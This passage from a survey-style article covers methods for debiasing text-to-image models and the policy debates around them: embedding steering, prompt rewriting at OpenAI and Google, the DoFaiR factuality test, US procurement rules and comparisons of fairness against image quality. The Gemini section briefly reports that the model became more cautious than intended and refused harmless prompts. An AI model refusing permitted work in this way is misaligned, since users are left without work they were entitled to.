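A neutral embedding doesn't specify a demographic group, so the generator's own skew can still shape the image, and tests on newer models suggest that this often happens. Sambandham and Schön (2026), in *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation*, adapted FairImagen to FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and generated groups of two to four people in 30 occupations. They measured the largest gap between any group's share and an equal share, scaled so that 0 is perfect balance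 and 1 is the greatest possible skew. The gap for race barely changed on FLUX.1-dev, from 0.748 to 0.744, but fell from 0.615 to 0.385 on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. The second change is a clear improvement, although Sambandham and Schön describe FairImagen's balance as close to the original on both models.

Projection could also weaken explicit requests. If the system applies projection to the prompt "a female doctor", it removes some of the information the user supplied, much as the altered CLIP encoder did in the *SANER* test.

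Embedding arithmetic adds an attribute rather than removing one. Sambandham and Schön (2026), in *Embedding Arithmetic*, a paper from April, compute a vector for each attribute A from ten professions:

v_A = average over professions of [E("a photo of a female doctor") − E("a photo of a doctor")]

This example is for "female", and E is the text encoder. Averaging removes most of what is specific to any one profession. The system scales the vector to length 1 and adds it to the embedding of a new prompt:

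e_new = e + α × v_A

The method samples each image's attribute from the target distribution, as Fair Diffusion does. Its table has 14 vectors, one for each of two genders, four races and their eight combinations. On FLUX.1-dev, each vector has 768 numbers, so the table takes up about 43 kilobytes. Generating an image takes 7.9 seconds with the method and 7.8 without it.

Sambandham and Schön tried different values of the strength α on two professions they had not used to build the vectors. Images of carpenters switched from male to female at about α = 0.75, while nurses switched from female to male only at about 1.5. Above 3.0, the people in the images stopped looking like carpenters or nurses. A single strength for all professions therefore has to be high enough for the most skewed one but low enough to keep each profession recognizable.

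A fixed vector can't respond to what the generator is actually drawing. In July 2026, Kim, Kim and Baik (2026), in *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization*, presented a method that updates the embedding during generation. It repeatedly estimates the finished image and uses CLIP to compare it with descriptions of the target group and the opposite group. It then adjusts a correction Δe to the embedding by minimising:

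L = λ₁ × L_attribute + λ₂ × L_profession + γ × ‖Δe‖²

The first term moves the image towards the target group, the second keeps it close to the original prompt, and the third limits the size of the correction. FD for gender fell from 0.54 to 0.13 for six professions with Stable Diffusion 2.1. A separate classifier, FairFace, counted the images in each group, so the result doesn't depend only on CLIP's labels.

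Updates late in generation changed only local details. The method is also more complex than embedding arithmetic. At each active step, it has to decode an image and backpropagate the loss through CLIP, the decoder and the denoising network, which takes time and memory.

### Scenes with several people

A change to the embedding usually affects everyone in the picture. If the system selects "Black female" for the prompt "a group of nurses", it shifts all the nurses toward that description. Demographic shares may be balanced over many images, but the group in each image looks uniform. Entanglement-free attention, which is designed to preserve the background, also applies one correction to the whole scene.

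In October 2026, Sambandham and Schön introduced spatially gated steering, which gives each person a separate correction. On FLUX.1-dev, with 21 denoising steps, it works as follows:

1. The model generates normally for the first few steps, until the people begin to separate from the background.
2. A small network reads the model's attention maps and produces a mask for each person.
3. The system randomly assigns each person one of eight combinations of gender and race.
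4. For each of the next six steps, the model makes one ordinary prediction and one extra prediction per person, using embedding arithmetic for the assigned combination.
5. The sampler applies the difference between the extra and ordinary predictions only inside that person's mask.

With K people, the combined prediction is:

v_final = v_base + λ × Σᵢ (vᵢ − v_base) ⊙ Mᵢ

FLUX.1-dev predicts a direction of movement, v, instead of the noise. Mᵢ is the mask for person i, which is 1 inside their outline and 0 elsewhere. The symbol ⊙ means point-by-point multiplication.

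The mask network has 1.2 million weights and was trained on 1,440 generated scenes. An existing segmentation model labelled the people in these scenes, so nobody had to outline them by hand.

Sambandham and Schön compared the method with embedding arithmetic on 4,500 images per method and model. They measured diversity within each image by normalised entropy, which is 0 if everyone has the same combination of gender and race. In the two skew columns, 0 means perfect balance.

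| Model | Method | Diversity within images | Race skew | Gender skew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | None | 0.524 | 0.748 | 0.608 |
| FLUX.1-dev | Embedding arithmetic | 0.285 | 0.079 | 0.434 |
| FLUX.1-dev | Spatially gated | 0.794 | 0.299 | 0.504 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | None | 0.549 | 0.615 | 0.367 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | Embedding arithmetic | 0.319 | 0.069 | 0.303 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | Spatially gated | 0.832 | 0.306 | 0.233 |

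Embedding arithmetic gave the best racial balance overall but made the people within each image more alike than they were originally. Spatially gated steering came close to the highest diversity that random assignment can achieve. Even if every person matched their assigned combination, diversity would average about 0.85 for these group sizes, because some people would be assigned the same combination by chance.

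The diversity score can be high even when gender is skewed, because two men of different races count as different combinations. On FLUX.1-dev, a gender skew of 0.504 corresponds to a 75/25 split, only slightly better than the original 80/20. The method assigned men and women equally often, so about half of the assignments to the less common gender must have failed.

In an online study with 65 completed sessions, participants judged the spatially gated images more diverse than those from each alternative method in 88–90% of comparisons. They also preferred the gated images to those from embedding arithmetic for following the prompt (89%), but had no clear preference between the gated images and the original model's.

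Each additional person requires six more passes through the network. On an A6000 GPU with 48 GB of memory, generating an ordinary image took 7.8 seconds. Steering two people took 12.3 seconds, three took 14.6 and four took 16.8. Processing the extra predictions together would save time but use more memory, and Sambandham and Schön could not test this on their hardware.

Corrections can still spread to the wrong person or to the background. When steering began at the third of the 21 steps instead of the fifth, accuracy rose slightly, but the background changed much more and the images matched their prompts less well. The attention maps don't yet separate people reliably that early, so the masks let the correction spread beyond the intended person.

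Similar errors occur in scenes with more people. The share of people whose race matched the one assigned to them fell from 84% with two people to 72% with three and 64% with four. For groups of four, using masks taken from finished images raised the share to 70%, so better masks would fix only part of the problem.

Stronger steering doesn't correct the remaining errors. On FLUX.1-dev, raising the steering strength α from 2.0 to 3.5 reduced accuracy from 71% to 44% for race and from 76% to 57% for gender, and made the images visibly worse.

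The method also steers attributes that the prompt already specifies. Given "four male doctors", it still assigns some of the doctors to be women. Sambandham and Schön suggest a simple prompt parser that would turn off steering for such attributes.

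## Rewriting prompts in deployed products

Some products use a language model or a simple program to rewrite the user's prompt, turning "a portrait of a vet" into, say, "a portrait of a Black woman in her fifties who works as a vet". The generator then draws what the new text describes. This approach depends on checking which attributes the user has already specified, a step that is optional for methods that steer the image itself. The company can add or alter the rewriting at any time because it doesn't have to retrain the generator or change its sampler. If the product shows only the finished image, users may not know that it changed their prompt.

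### The procedure and its errors

Rewriting takes five steps:

1. Detect whether the prompt calls for a person.
2. Decide whether the prompt leaves the attribute open.
3. Draw a value from the target distribution.
4. Insert the value into the prompt in words.
5. Generate the image.

A prompt rewriter draws attribute values the same way as methods that steer inside the model. Deciding whether a prompt leaves an attribute open is harder, because the prompt can determine the attribute without naming it. "The Founding Fathers" contains no word for race, so a system that only looks for such words would treat race as open. To avoid this mistake, the system needs some knowledge of history or a way to look it up.

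| Step | Wrong decision | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a person | Misses a person | The generator's usual skew |
| Detect a person | Finds a person where there is none | People or human features in a picture of something else |
| Decide whether the attribute is open | Treats an open attribute as settled | The generator's usual skew |
| Decide whether the attribute is open | Treats a settled attribute as open | A picture that contradicts the request or the historical record |
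| Draw a value | Favours some values | A new skew, which comes from the rewriter |
| Insert the value | Uses a word with other associations | Changes to the setting or to other people in the scene |
| Generate | Ignores the inserted word | The generator's usual skew |

When the system misses an open prompt, the user simply gets the image that the generator would have made anyway. If *r* is the fraction of open prompts that the system rewrites, and the generator always follows the inserted words, a group's overall share is:

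overall share = r × target share + (1 − r) × original share

If 90% of the images originally show men and the system rewrites 75% of open prompts (r = 0.75) with a 50% target, 60% of the images will still show men. Rewriting a prompt that should have stayed as it was is a more conspicuous error than missing an open prompt, because the picture is plainly wrong. A system that rewrites more readily will miss fewer open prompts but produce more of these wrong pictures.

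### DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3

In July 2022, OpenAI announced a new technique intended to make DALL·E 2's images of people reflect the diversity of the world's population, which is a form of proportional representation. It applied to prompts that describe a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter", and was separate from the reweighting of DALL·E 2's filtered training data. OpenAI said that it applied the technique "at the system level" but did not explain how it worked, so prompt rewriting is plausible but unconfirmed.

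In OpenAI's internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds after the change. If that is a ratio of probabilities, at most about 8% of users said so before, but the figure could have risen from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%. OpenAI also did not report what share of the images showed any demographic group.

According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), the language model GPT-4 writes the prompts that ChatGPT sends to DALL·E 3 and fills in details when a request is vague. OpenAI calls this "grounding" the prompt. In an early trial, the people in the images were mostly white, young and female. In response, OpenAI tuned ChatGPT's instructions so that it would describe a more diverse range of people.

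OpenAI also tested a second language model that rewrote ChatGPT's prompt again before generation. OpenAI scored each combination by its accuracy on a set of tasks that represented the desired behaviour. The scores are meaningful only in comparison with one another.

| ChatGPT's instructions | No second rewrite | Second rewrite by GPT-4 | Second rewrite by fine-tuned GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 60.8 | 71.6 | 71.1 |
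| Tuned | 64.0 | 75.3 | 77.1 |

OpenAI first deployed the version that scored 64.0, which had tuned instructions but no second rewrite, citing trade-offs between latency, performance and user experience. The product therefore launched with about a fifth of the improvement OpenAI had measured in testing.

The system card also documents several errors in the procedure. In one case, it added "a middle-aged Filipino man with tan skin" and a young white woman with freckles to a request for a palace built of potatoes and ruled by tiny potato kings. In another, adding the word "Japanese" to a description of an elderly man reading in a park changed the blurred background as well as the man. Describing one person's race could also affect how other people in the scene looked. When a prompt described a male guitarist as Asian, the female violinist beside him tended to look Asian too, although the prompt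 did not specify her race. Describing him as African did not have this effect.

Rewriting can also remove information that a later step needs. To avoid depicting public figures, ChatGPT replaced their names with descriptions. "Nelson Mandela" became "a well-respected elderly black politician", which keeps his race, but "Kim Jong-un" became "a political leader", which omits his. If a diversity step ran after the second replacement, it would receive a prompt that doesn't specify race.

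OpenAI acknowledged that automatic rewriting may change a prompt's meaning, carry its own biases and conflict with the user's preferences. It also noted that its choices might not match the demographic make-up of any particular culture or region. Its aim was more modest than reflecting the world's population.

### Google's suspension of Gemini's images of people

Google added image generation to its Gemini app in early February 2024, using its Imagen 2 model. About three weeks later, it suspended the generation of all images of people. According to MobileSyrup (2024), Gemini had drawn racially diverse groups when users asked for Nazi-era German soldiers, and had added non-white people to pictures of the Founding Fathers. Gizmodo (2024) also reported that Gemini had drawn Black Vikings and had apparently refused to generate images of white people.

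Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's explanation on 23 February in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024), which described two separate faults. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Over time, the model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts, wrongly treating them as sensitive.

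The pictures of soldiers fit the case where a system treats an already determined attribute as unspecified. The refusals came from a separate decision about whether to generate an image at all, so better historical knowledge would not have corrected them.

Raghavan mentioned only "tuning", not rewritten prompts. "Tuning" could mean fine-tuning, standing instructions to a language model, or both, so Google's account doesn't establish that prompt rewriting caused the failure. Any method that applies one target to every picture of a person could produce the same result.

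### Measuring the loss of historical accuracy

Gemini's errors became known through individual examples, which can't show how common such errors are. *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced DoFaiR, a test for measuring such errors. It has 756 entries, 600 about race and 156 about gender. Each entry names a historical event, a group of participants, the group's majority race or gender, and every race or gender present in the group.

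GPT-4o proposed the events and participants. A search system then retrieved passages from Wikipedia, and GPT-4o used them to label the facts. Two people checked 130 of the entries and judged about 93% of the labels correct.

Wan and colleagues asked DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0 for images of the faces of representative participants. They then repeated each request with one of two added phrases. In one, they asked for people "from diverse gender / racial groups", adapting the wording to the attribute. In the other, they added the condition that anyone could hold the role, whatever their gender, skin colour or race. They labelled the faces with the FairFace classifier.

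The main accuracy score is the share of possible groups whose presence or absence in the image matches the record. Suppose the record contains only white participants, and the image shows white, Black and East Asian people. The image correctly includes white people and correctly omits four of FairFace's seven race groups, but it wrongly includes Black and East Asian people, so it scores 5/7, or 71%.

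Each phrase lowered DALL·E 3's accuracy on race from 64.9% to about 56.5%. The table shows the results for the phrase about anyone holding the role, along with three attempts to recover the lost accuracy. The last column, calculated from the paper's diversity measure, shows how many more race groups an image contains, on average, than the record does.

| Prompt for DALL·E 3 | Accuracy, race | Accuracy, gender | Extra race groups |
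|---|---|---|---|
| No diversity phrase | 64.9% | 78.4% | 1.3 |
| Diversity phrase | 56.4% | 69.7% | 2.2 |
| Diversity phrase, with step-by-step reasoning | 62.9% | 71.8% | 1.6 |
| Diversity phrase, with facts recalled by a language model | 60.9% | 78.1% | 1.8 |
| Diversity phrase, with facts retrieved from Wikipedia | 69.5% | 79.3% | 1.0 |

The phrase lowered accuracy by 8.5 percentage points on race and 8.6 on gender. Wan and colleagues report a loss of 11.03% across both phrases, which appears to be relative rather than in percentage points. For the other phrase, the paper lists identical gender scores for DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion, probably because of a copying error, so that phrase's gender result is less reliable.

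DALL·E 3 was often wrong even without a diversity phrase. Some of that error probably comes from the classifier, because misreading one face in a crowd is enough to add a group that isn't there. Much of the classifier's error should affect images generated both with and without the phrase, so the drop in accuracy after adding it is more informative than the accuracy level.

The experiment adds the same phrase to every historical prompt, so it measures what happens when a product skips the second step of the procedure and treats every attribute as open. A product that correctly left historical prompts unchanged would avoid this loss.

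Wan and colleagues propose Fact-Augmented Intervention, which supplies the missing knowledge. One version searches Wikipedia for the demographic make-up of the participants. A language model then turns the passages into instructions and adds them to the image prompt. The other version skips the search and has a language model generate this information from its training.

Step-by-step reasoning alone was less effective. In some cases the language model correctly worked out that only men had taken part in an event, but then followed the diversity phrase and planned how to change that. It needed both the facts and an instruction to put them first.

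Retrieval raised accuracy above that of prompts with no diversity phrase, but the test favours it because the system builds its searches in the same way that the benchmark's labels were created, and both use Wikipedia. Retrieval would probably do worse on events that Wikipedia covers poorly. DoFaiR also contains only historical prompts, so it doesn't test whether retrieval would preserve diversity for a prompt such as "a doctor". Retrieval also adds a search and another call to a language model, and OpenAI had already left out a simpler second rewrite partly because of latency.

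### OpenAI's figures for 4o image generation

In March 2025, OpenAI introduced 4o image generation, which builds the image generator into the language model GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) compares it with DALL·E 3 on underspecified prompts such as "a doctor" and "a happy person". OpenAI generated 20 images per prompt and labelled them automatically. These are the results for prompts that ask for one person:

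| Measure | DALL·E 3 | 4o image generation |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 86% | 79% |
| White people | 90% | 67% |
| Black people | 0% | 19% |
| East Asian people | 7% | 2% |
| Light skin | 90% | 59% |
| Prompts that gave more than one gender | 35% | 46% |
| Prompts that gave more than one race | 52% | 85% |
| Entropy for gender | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Entropy for race | 0.13 | 0.36 |

The newer system was more varied on every overall measure, but one group gained most of the share that white people lost, and East Asian people appeared less often. Neither system produced a measurable share of people with very dark skin.

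OpenAI reports a gender entropy of 0.27, much lower than the 0.74 expected from the overall shares of 79% men and 21% women. OpenAI probably calculated entropy for each prompt and then averaged the results, which would mean that the images for individual prompts are far more one-sided than the pool as a whole.

The share of mixed prompts supports this reading. In 54% of cases, all 20 images showed the same gender, far more often than even a 90/10 split would produce. A user who repeatedly asks for the same occupation will often see no change between the two systems, even though the overall share of men fell by seven points.

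DALL·E 3's result of 86% men also differs from OpenAI's early trial, where the images were mostly female. Much of the difference could come from the prompts, since the trial used whatever its users typed and the later test used OpenAI's own list of underspecified prompts. Onoda and colleagues saw a similar reversal in FLUX.1-dev when the prompts changed. OpenAI may also have changed the rewriting between the trial and the test.

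OpenAI also tested prompts whose wording or historical context determines the attribute, such as "the founding fathers". The people in the images had the expected attributes 92% of the time for DALL·E 3 and 97% for 4o image generation. A newer system can therefore be more varied when the prompt leaves the attribute open and more accurate when it doesn't. Better decisions in the second step should have this effect, but the two systems also differ in architecture and training, and OpenAI did not test how much of the improvement came from rewriting.

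OpenAI has not published comparable figures for its later generators. Its *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, from April, covers whether the system blocks content such as sexual or violent images, but includes no demographic evaluation. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), from September, does not include one either. The omission matters because version 2.0 added a "thinking" mode that can search the web and develop a basic prompt before drawing. This mode could look up historical facts, much as Wan and colleagues propose, and it also gives a language model more opportunities to affect who appears in the image.

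### Defaults, user intent and disclosure

Raghavan argues that Gemini should show a variety of people by default because its users come from all over the world. In this view, someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog may want a range of people and probably doesn't want only one ethnicity. Leaving the prompt unchanged doesn't make the choice of whom to draw neutral. In OpenAI's early trial of DALL·E 3, users who left the details open mostly received young white women.

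One argument against silent rewriting is that it can override what the user meant. A person who types "a nurse" may have a particular nurse in mind and not think to describe her. If the product adds a description without showing it, the user can't tell whether an unexpected result came from the prompt, the rewriter or the generator, and so can't easily correct it. Participants in the *POET* study wanted more variety for some tasks than for others, which suggests that no single default will suit everyone.

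Much of the disagreement depends on whether a company is more responsible for an attribute it inserts than for a skew it knows about and leaves in place. People who think so will prefer to send the user's prompt to the model unchanged. Others will see both as defaults the company has chosen and ask which serves users better. The dispute is narrower than the Gemini episode suggests, because neither Google nor OpenAI defends overriding an explicit request. Google's Raghavan wrote that a user who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should get exactly that. OpenAI expects its model to follow the attributes a user specifies even when the result is historically inaccurate.

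Disclosure would answer part of the objection, but how much depends on what the company discloses. If it publishes only a general instruction to vary gender and ethnicity, users learn that their prompts may change, but not what changed in a given image. Showing the rewritten prompt beside each image would let users find and delete additions, such as the Filipino man in the potato example. It could also reveal stereotypes that the rewriter introduces, such as the gendered words that Park and colleagues recovered from embeddings when a system prompt was in use.

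Showing users the rewritten prompt reveals an intervention only if it was made in the text. If a company fine-tunes the generator for variety or steers its internal features, there may be no added words to show. A rule that covered only rewritten prompts would give companies a reason to move the same intervention into the weights, where users would have more trouble finding it. Publishing the measured share of each demographic group in images from typical prompts would cover both kinds of intervention.

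OpenAI also notes that users can specify attributes or change their personalisation settings. The company eventually aims to adapt underspecified images to each user's location, which is a different target from the one it announced for DALL·E 2. Images that match local demographics might seem more natural to many users, but they would be wrong for a designer in Oslo who needs pictures for a campaign in Lagos. OpenAI says that its data do not imply a single "correct" balance.

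### The US order on "woke AI"

President Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, signed on 23 July 2025, treats some of these interventions as a fault. It includes "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" in its description of diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Its first example is a model that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings in images. TechRepublic's *Trump Exec Order Mandates No 'Woke' AI in Government* connects the order's examples to Google's Gemini and Meta's Imagine. The order attributes the problem to training that put DEI ahead of accuracy, whereas Google attributed it to tuning that lacked exceptions.

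The order tells federal agencies to buy only large language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and prioritize historical accuracy. "Ideological neutrality" forbids developers from intentionally encoding partisan or ideological judgments, unless the user prompted those judgments or can readily see them. The order doesn't ban diverse defaults in products for the public.

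Pictures of Black Founding Fathers would be hard to reconcile with the first principle. A prompt for "a doctor" has no single factual answer, so a rewriter that varies the doctor's race would mainly raise a question under the second principle. Because the order makes an exception for judgments that users can readily see, a vendor would probably be safer showing the rewrite than hiding it. The order does not specify what mix of doctors would count as unmanipulated, or whether a vendor may leave a known skew in place.

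It defines a large language model as a generative model that produces natural-language responses to prompts. This excludes a separate image generator. A chat model that rewrites prompts for an image generator appears to meet the definition, as does GPT-4o, which generates both text and images.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which directs how agencies apply such orders, issued its guidance in December 2025. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) requires agencies to put the principles into new contracts for language models and obtain basic documentation from vendors. Agencies may also ask for system prompts and the results of bias tests. For image generators, agencies must use the guidance to decide what documents to request "where practicable". The guidance expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

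Hickok (2026) wrote in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* that early enforcement was weak. Vendors could evaluate their own models, and agencies had to change existing contracts only as far as practicable. By March 2026, according to Hickok, the administration had not imposed the promised penalties for models that fell short.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, spent most of 2026 drafting a standard contract clause. The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), applied to all "Artificial Intelligence capabilities". By August, the proposed clause's title referred specifically to large language models (Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001*, 2026). That wording fits a chatbot that generates images better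 than it fits an image generator sold separately.

The final clause became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October 2026. Will (2026) reports in *‘Hallelujah’* that GSA removed the list of principles and now asks contractors for "reasonable efforts" to prioritise accuracy and objectivity. Contractors must still supply documents about the principles on request. A day later, the Pentagon issued its own template contract language and told its buyers that compliance with the White House directives was mandatory, according to Harper (2026) in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*.

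GSA also kept the right to test language models for "unsolicited ideological content". A race or gender that a rewriter adds is unsolicited, so a vendor's risk depends on whether the addition counts as "ideological". Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will that she did not know exactly what the phrase means.

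## Fairness gained against image quality and prompt fidelity

Debiasing can make images look worse or match the prompt less well, whether a developer changes the prompt or the model. Many papers report that their method balances groups better than rival methods do and causes almost no loss of quality. These claims are hard to compare because both results depend on how the researchers ran the test.

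### Why results from different papers cannot be ranked

A 2024 method by Li, Shen and colleagues learns a direction in the generator's internal features for each group and moves the image along it. When Shi and colleagues tested it on Stable Diffusion 1.5, fairness discrepancy (FD) fell from 0.752 to 0.052 for age and from 0.558 to 0.175 for race. Chen and colleagues tested it on the same generator for HoloFair and found almost no effect. On neutral prompts, normalised entropy went from 0.615 to 0.616 for age and from 0.605 to 0.606 for race.

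The two tests used different prompts, classifiers and targets. Shi and colleagues tested four occupations with the FairFace classifier and counted only people under 20 as young. HoloFair used its own classifiers and neutral prompts for "a person", and its youngest group included people up to age 29. Researchers may also tune a rival's method less carefully than their own.

Results for unmodified models vary just as much. HoloFair used neutral prompts and found that FLUX.1-dev had a gender entropy equivalent to a 75/25 split. Chen, Zhang and colleagues' FairFlow study used prompts that named occupations and gave the same model a gender score of 0.084 out of 1, equivalent to a 96/4 split.

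Even quality scores with the same name can be on different scales. A typical CLIP score is about 0.23 in HoloFair and 0.71 in the FairFlow study, which used a different version of CLIP and probably a different scaling. A reliable comparison therefore needs one team to run every method on the same model, with the same prompts, classifier and target.

### HoloFair's comparison

Chen and colleagues compared Fair-GRPO, their reinforcement learning method, with several others. MGBI is HoloFair's combined fairness score, and the aesthetic score comes from a model trained on human ratings. Higher values are better in every column except FID.

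| Generator | Method | MGBI | CLIP score | Aesthetic score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | None | 0.521 | 0.229 | 5.79 | 143.3 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Fine-tuning on balanced faces | 0.619 | 0.219 | 5.34 | 140.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Unified Concept Editing (UCE) | 0.577 | 0.231 | 5.78 | 137.3 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Balancing Act | 0.579 | 0.231 | 5.79 | 155.6 |
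| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Fair-GRPO | 0.677 | 0.232 | 5.76 | 135.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | None | 0.655 | 0.220 | 5.79 | 165.4 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | UCE | 0.651 | 0.221 | 5.78 | 142.3 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Balancing Act | 0.664 | 0.220 | 5.79 | 172.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Learned directions (Li, Shen and colleagues) | 0.662 | 0.219 | 5.78 | 144.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Entanglement-free attention | 0.708 | 0.221 | 5.78 | 140.0 |
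| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Fair-GRPO | 0.788 | 0.224 | 5.76 | 134.5 |

On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, fine-tuning produced the second-largest gain in fairness and the only clear loss of quality. The aesthetic score fell by 0.45, compared with 0.03 for Fair-GRPO, and the CLIP score also fell. The printed MGBI is 0.619, but its two components give 0.597. The ranking is the same with either value. The training images were mostly face photographs collected to train classifiers, so the loss may come more from that dataset than from fine-tuning on balanced images in general.

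In HoloFair's tests, which don't cover professions, UCE and Balancing Act improved fairness moderately on the newer generator but hardly changed it on Stable Diffusion 1.5. UCE had done much better in its developers' own tests, where they edited a list of professions and then measured those same professions.

Fair-GRPO ranked first on both generators, but it had an advantage over the other methods because it was trained using the classifiers that produced the scores. It also did not lead on every prompt. For "successful" on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Balancing Act had higher entropy for gender (0.544 versus 0.307), age (0.546 versus 0.413) and race (0.970 versus 0.771).

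Chen and colleagues also overstate how much Fair-GRPO improved the match between images and prompts. The CLIP score rose from 0.2288 to 0.2317, a gain of 1.3%. They report a gain of 9% because they give the starting score as 0.2122, which is the original model's PickScore, a different measure. The version trained with only the gender reward had a CLIP score of 0.2253, below the original model's, which contradicts their conclusion that rewarding fairness consistently improves the match.

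### FairFlow's comparison

Chen, Zhang and colleagues compared FairFlow with four other methods on two newer generators. They generated six images for each of 100 occupations not used to develop FairFlow, and labelled the people in them with the DeepFace classifier. Two of the four other methods were Weak Guidance, which adds the embedding of a target group to the prompt's embedding, and BiasNeuron, which locates neurons linked to bias and retrains them.

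A fairness score of 1 means equal shares. MUSIQ is a model that predicts how good an image looks without using the prompt or reference images. The last two columns average separate runs for gender, race and the two combined.

| Generator | Method | Gender fairness | Race fairness | CLIP score | MUSIQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | None | 0.084 | 0.164 | 0.712 | 0.735 |
| FLUX.1-dev | Fair Diffusion | 0.244 | 0.464 | 0.680 | 0.741 |
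| FLUX.1-dev | Weak Guidance | 0.486 | 0.254 | 0.666 | 0.730 |
| FLUX.1-dev | FairImagen | 0.236 | 0.224 | 0.705 | 0.728 |
| FLUX.1-dev | BiasNeuron | 0.276 | 0.245 | 0.682 | 0.730 |
| FLUX.1-dev | FairFlow | 0.600 | 0.489 | 0.698 | 0.721 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | None | 0.113 | 0.176 | 0.707 | 0.749 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | Fair Diffusion | 0.648 | 0.468 | 0.574 | 0.488 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | Weak Guidance | 0.300 | 0.174 | 0.695 | 0.745 |
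| Stable Diffusion 3 | FairImagen | 0.173 | 0.218 | 0.684 | 0.718 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | BiasNeuron | 0.128 | 0.160 | 0.710 | 0.738 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | FairFlow | 0.597 | 0.656 | 0.693 | 0.715 |

Fair Diffusion achieved the best gender balance on Stable Diffusion 3, but image quality, measured by MUSIQ, fell by about a third, and prompt fidelity, measured by CLIP score, fell by about a fifth. On FLUX.1-dev, it lowered both scores only a little but also balanced gender much less. This may be because FLUX.1-dev doesn't normally use the kind of guidance that Fair Diffusion extends. The loss of quality on one generator doesn't predict the loss on another.

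BiasNeuron kept almost all of Stable Diffusion 3's image quality, but gender fairness barely rose and race fairness fell slightly. FairFlow ranked first or second on both gender and race fairness for each generator, with a small loss of quality. When the methods had to balance gender and race together on Stable Diffusion 3, Weak Guidance did slightly better than FairFlow on both fairness (0.508 vs. 0.494) and image quality measured by MUSIQ (0.739 vs. 0.670).

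The fairness scores may be too low because each occupation had only six images. The very low starting scores suggest that Chen, Zhang and colleagues scored each occupation separately and averaged the results. If so, a generator that chose a man or a woman for each image with equal probability would average only 0.69 for gender. FairFlow's 0.600 and Fair Diffusion's 0.648 would then be close to the highest score that random assignment can be expected to reach.

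To rank the methods, Chen, Zhang and colleagues combine fairness F and quality U in a single trade-off score:

U = √( (CLIP / original CLIP) × (MUSIQ / original MUSIQ) )

T = 2FU / (F + U)

The trade-off score T is the harmonic mean of fairness and quality, so it depends mostly on the lower of the two. In these tests that is usually fairness, by a wide margin, so a gain in fairness can raise T even when quality falls a lot. On Stable Diffusion 3, Fair Diffusion has the second-highest average T, at 0.608, despite its damaged images. BiasNeuron scores 0.241, slightly below the unmodified model, but a company that needs undamaged images would rank the two methods differently.

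Debiasing can also affect images for prompts unrelated to the bias. On 200 everyday captions from the COCO dataset, FairFlow kept at least 99% of the original quality, as measured by U, when it steered gender or race alone. When it steered both on Stable Diffusion 3, it kept 94%, compared with about 98% for FairImagen. Fair-GRPO was tested on only five unrelated prompts, including a café and some vegetables, and the images were compared by eye.

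The methods also slow image generation by different amounts. On Stable Diffusion 3, FairFlow added 0.06 seconds per image, Weak Guidance 0.17, FairImagen 3.2 and Fair Diffusion 6.0.

### What FID and CLIP score miss

FID compares two sets of images without looking at the prompts. A vision network turns each image into a list of features, and FID compares the features' means (μ) and covariances (Σ) in the generated set (g) and the reference set (r):

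FID = ‖μ_g − μ_r‖² + Tr(Σ_g + Σ_r − 2(Σ_g Σ_r)^½)

The demographic mix affects both terms of FID. With only one feature, FID is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. Suppose this feature averages 0 for women and 10 for men, with a standard deviation of 1 within each group. A reference set that is 20% men then has a mean of 2 and an overall standard deviation of 4.1. A generator that draws perfect pictures with a 50/50 split has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 5.1, so its FID is about 10. A generator that copied the 20% share would score 0, so FID would penalise the balanced generator although its pictures are just as good.

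Researchers can avoid this penalty by balancing the reference set, but FID then reflects demographic balance as well as picture quality. *Debias Anything* reports that one unmodified face generator had an FID of 54.9 against a reference set balanced by gender, 62.8 against one balanced by race and 73.9 against one balanced by eyeglasses. For HoloFair, Chen and colleagues took their reference set of real photographs from the same collection as their fine-tuning images. This favours the fine-tuned model, and more varied images may also match that collection better because of their demographic mix. The lower FID for Fair-GRPO is therefore weak evidence that its images became more realistic.

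FID also varies with the number of images evaluated. In *Debias Anything*, the same guidance setting had an FID of 11.6 with 5,000 images and 19.2 with 2,000. FID is calculated as if image features followed a normal distribution, so it can rank diffusion models wrongly.

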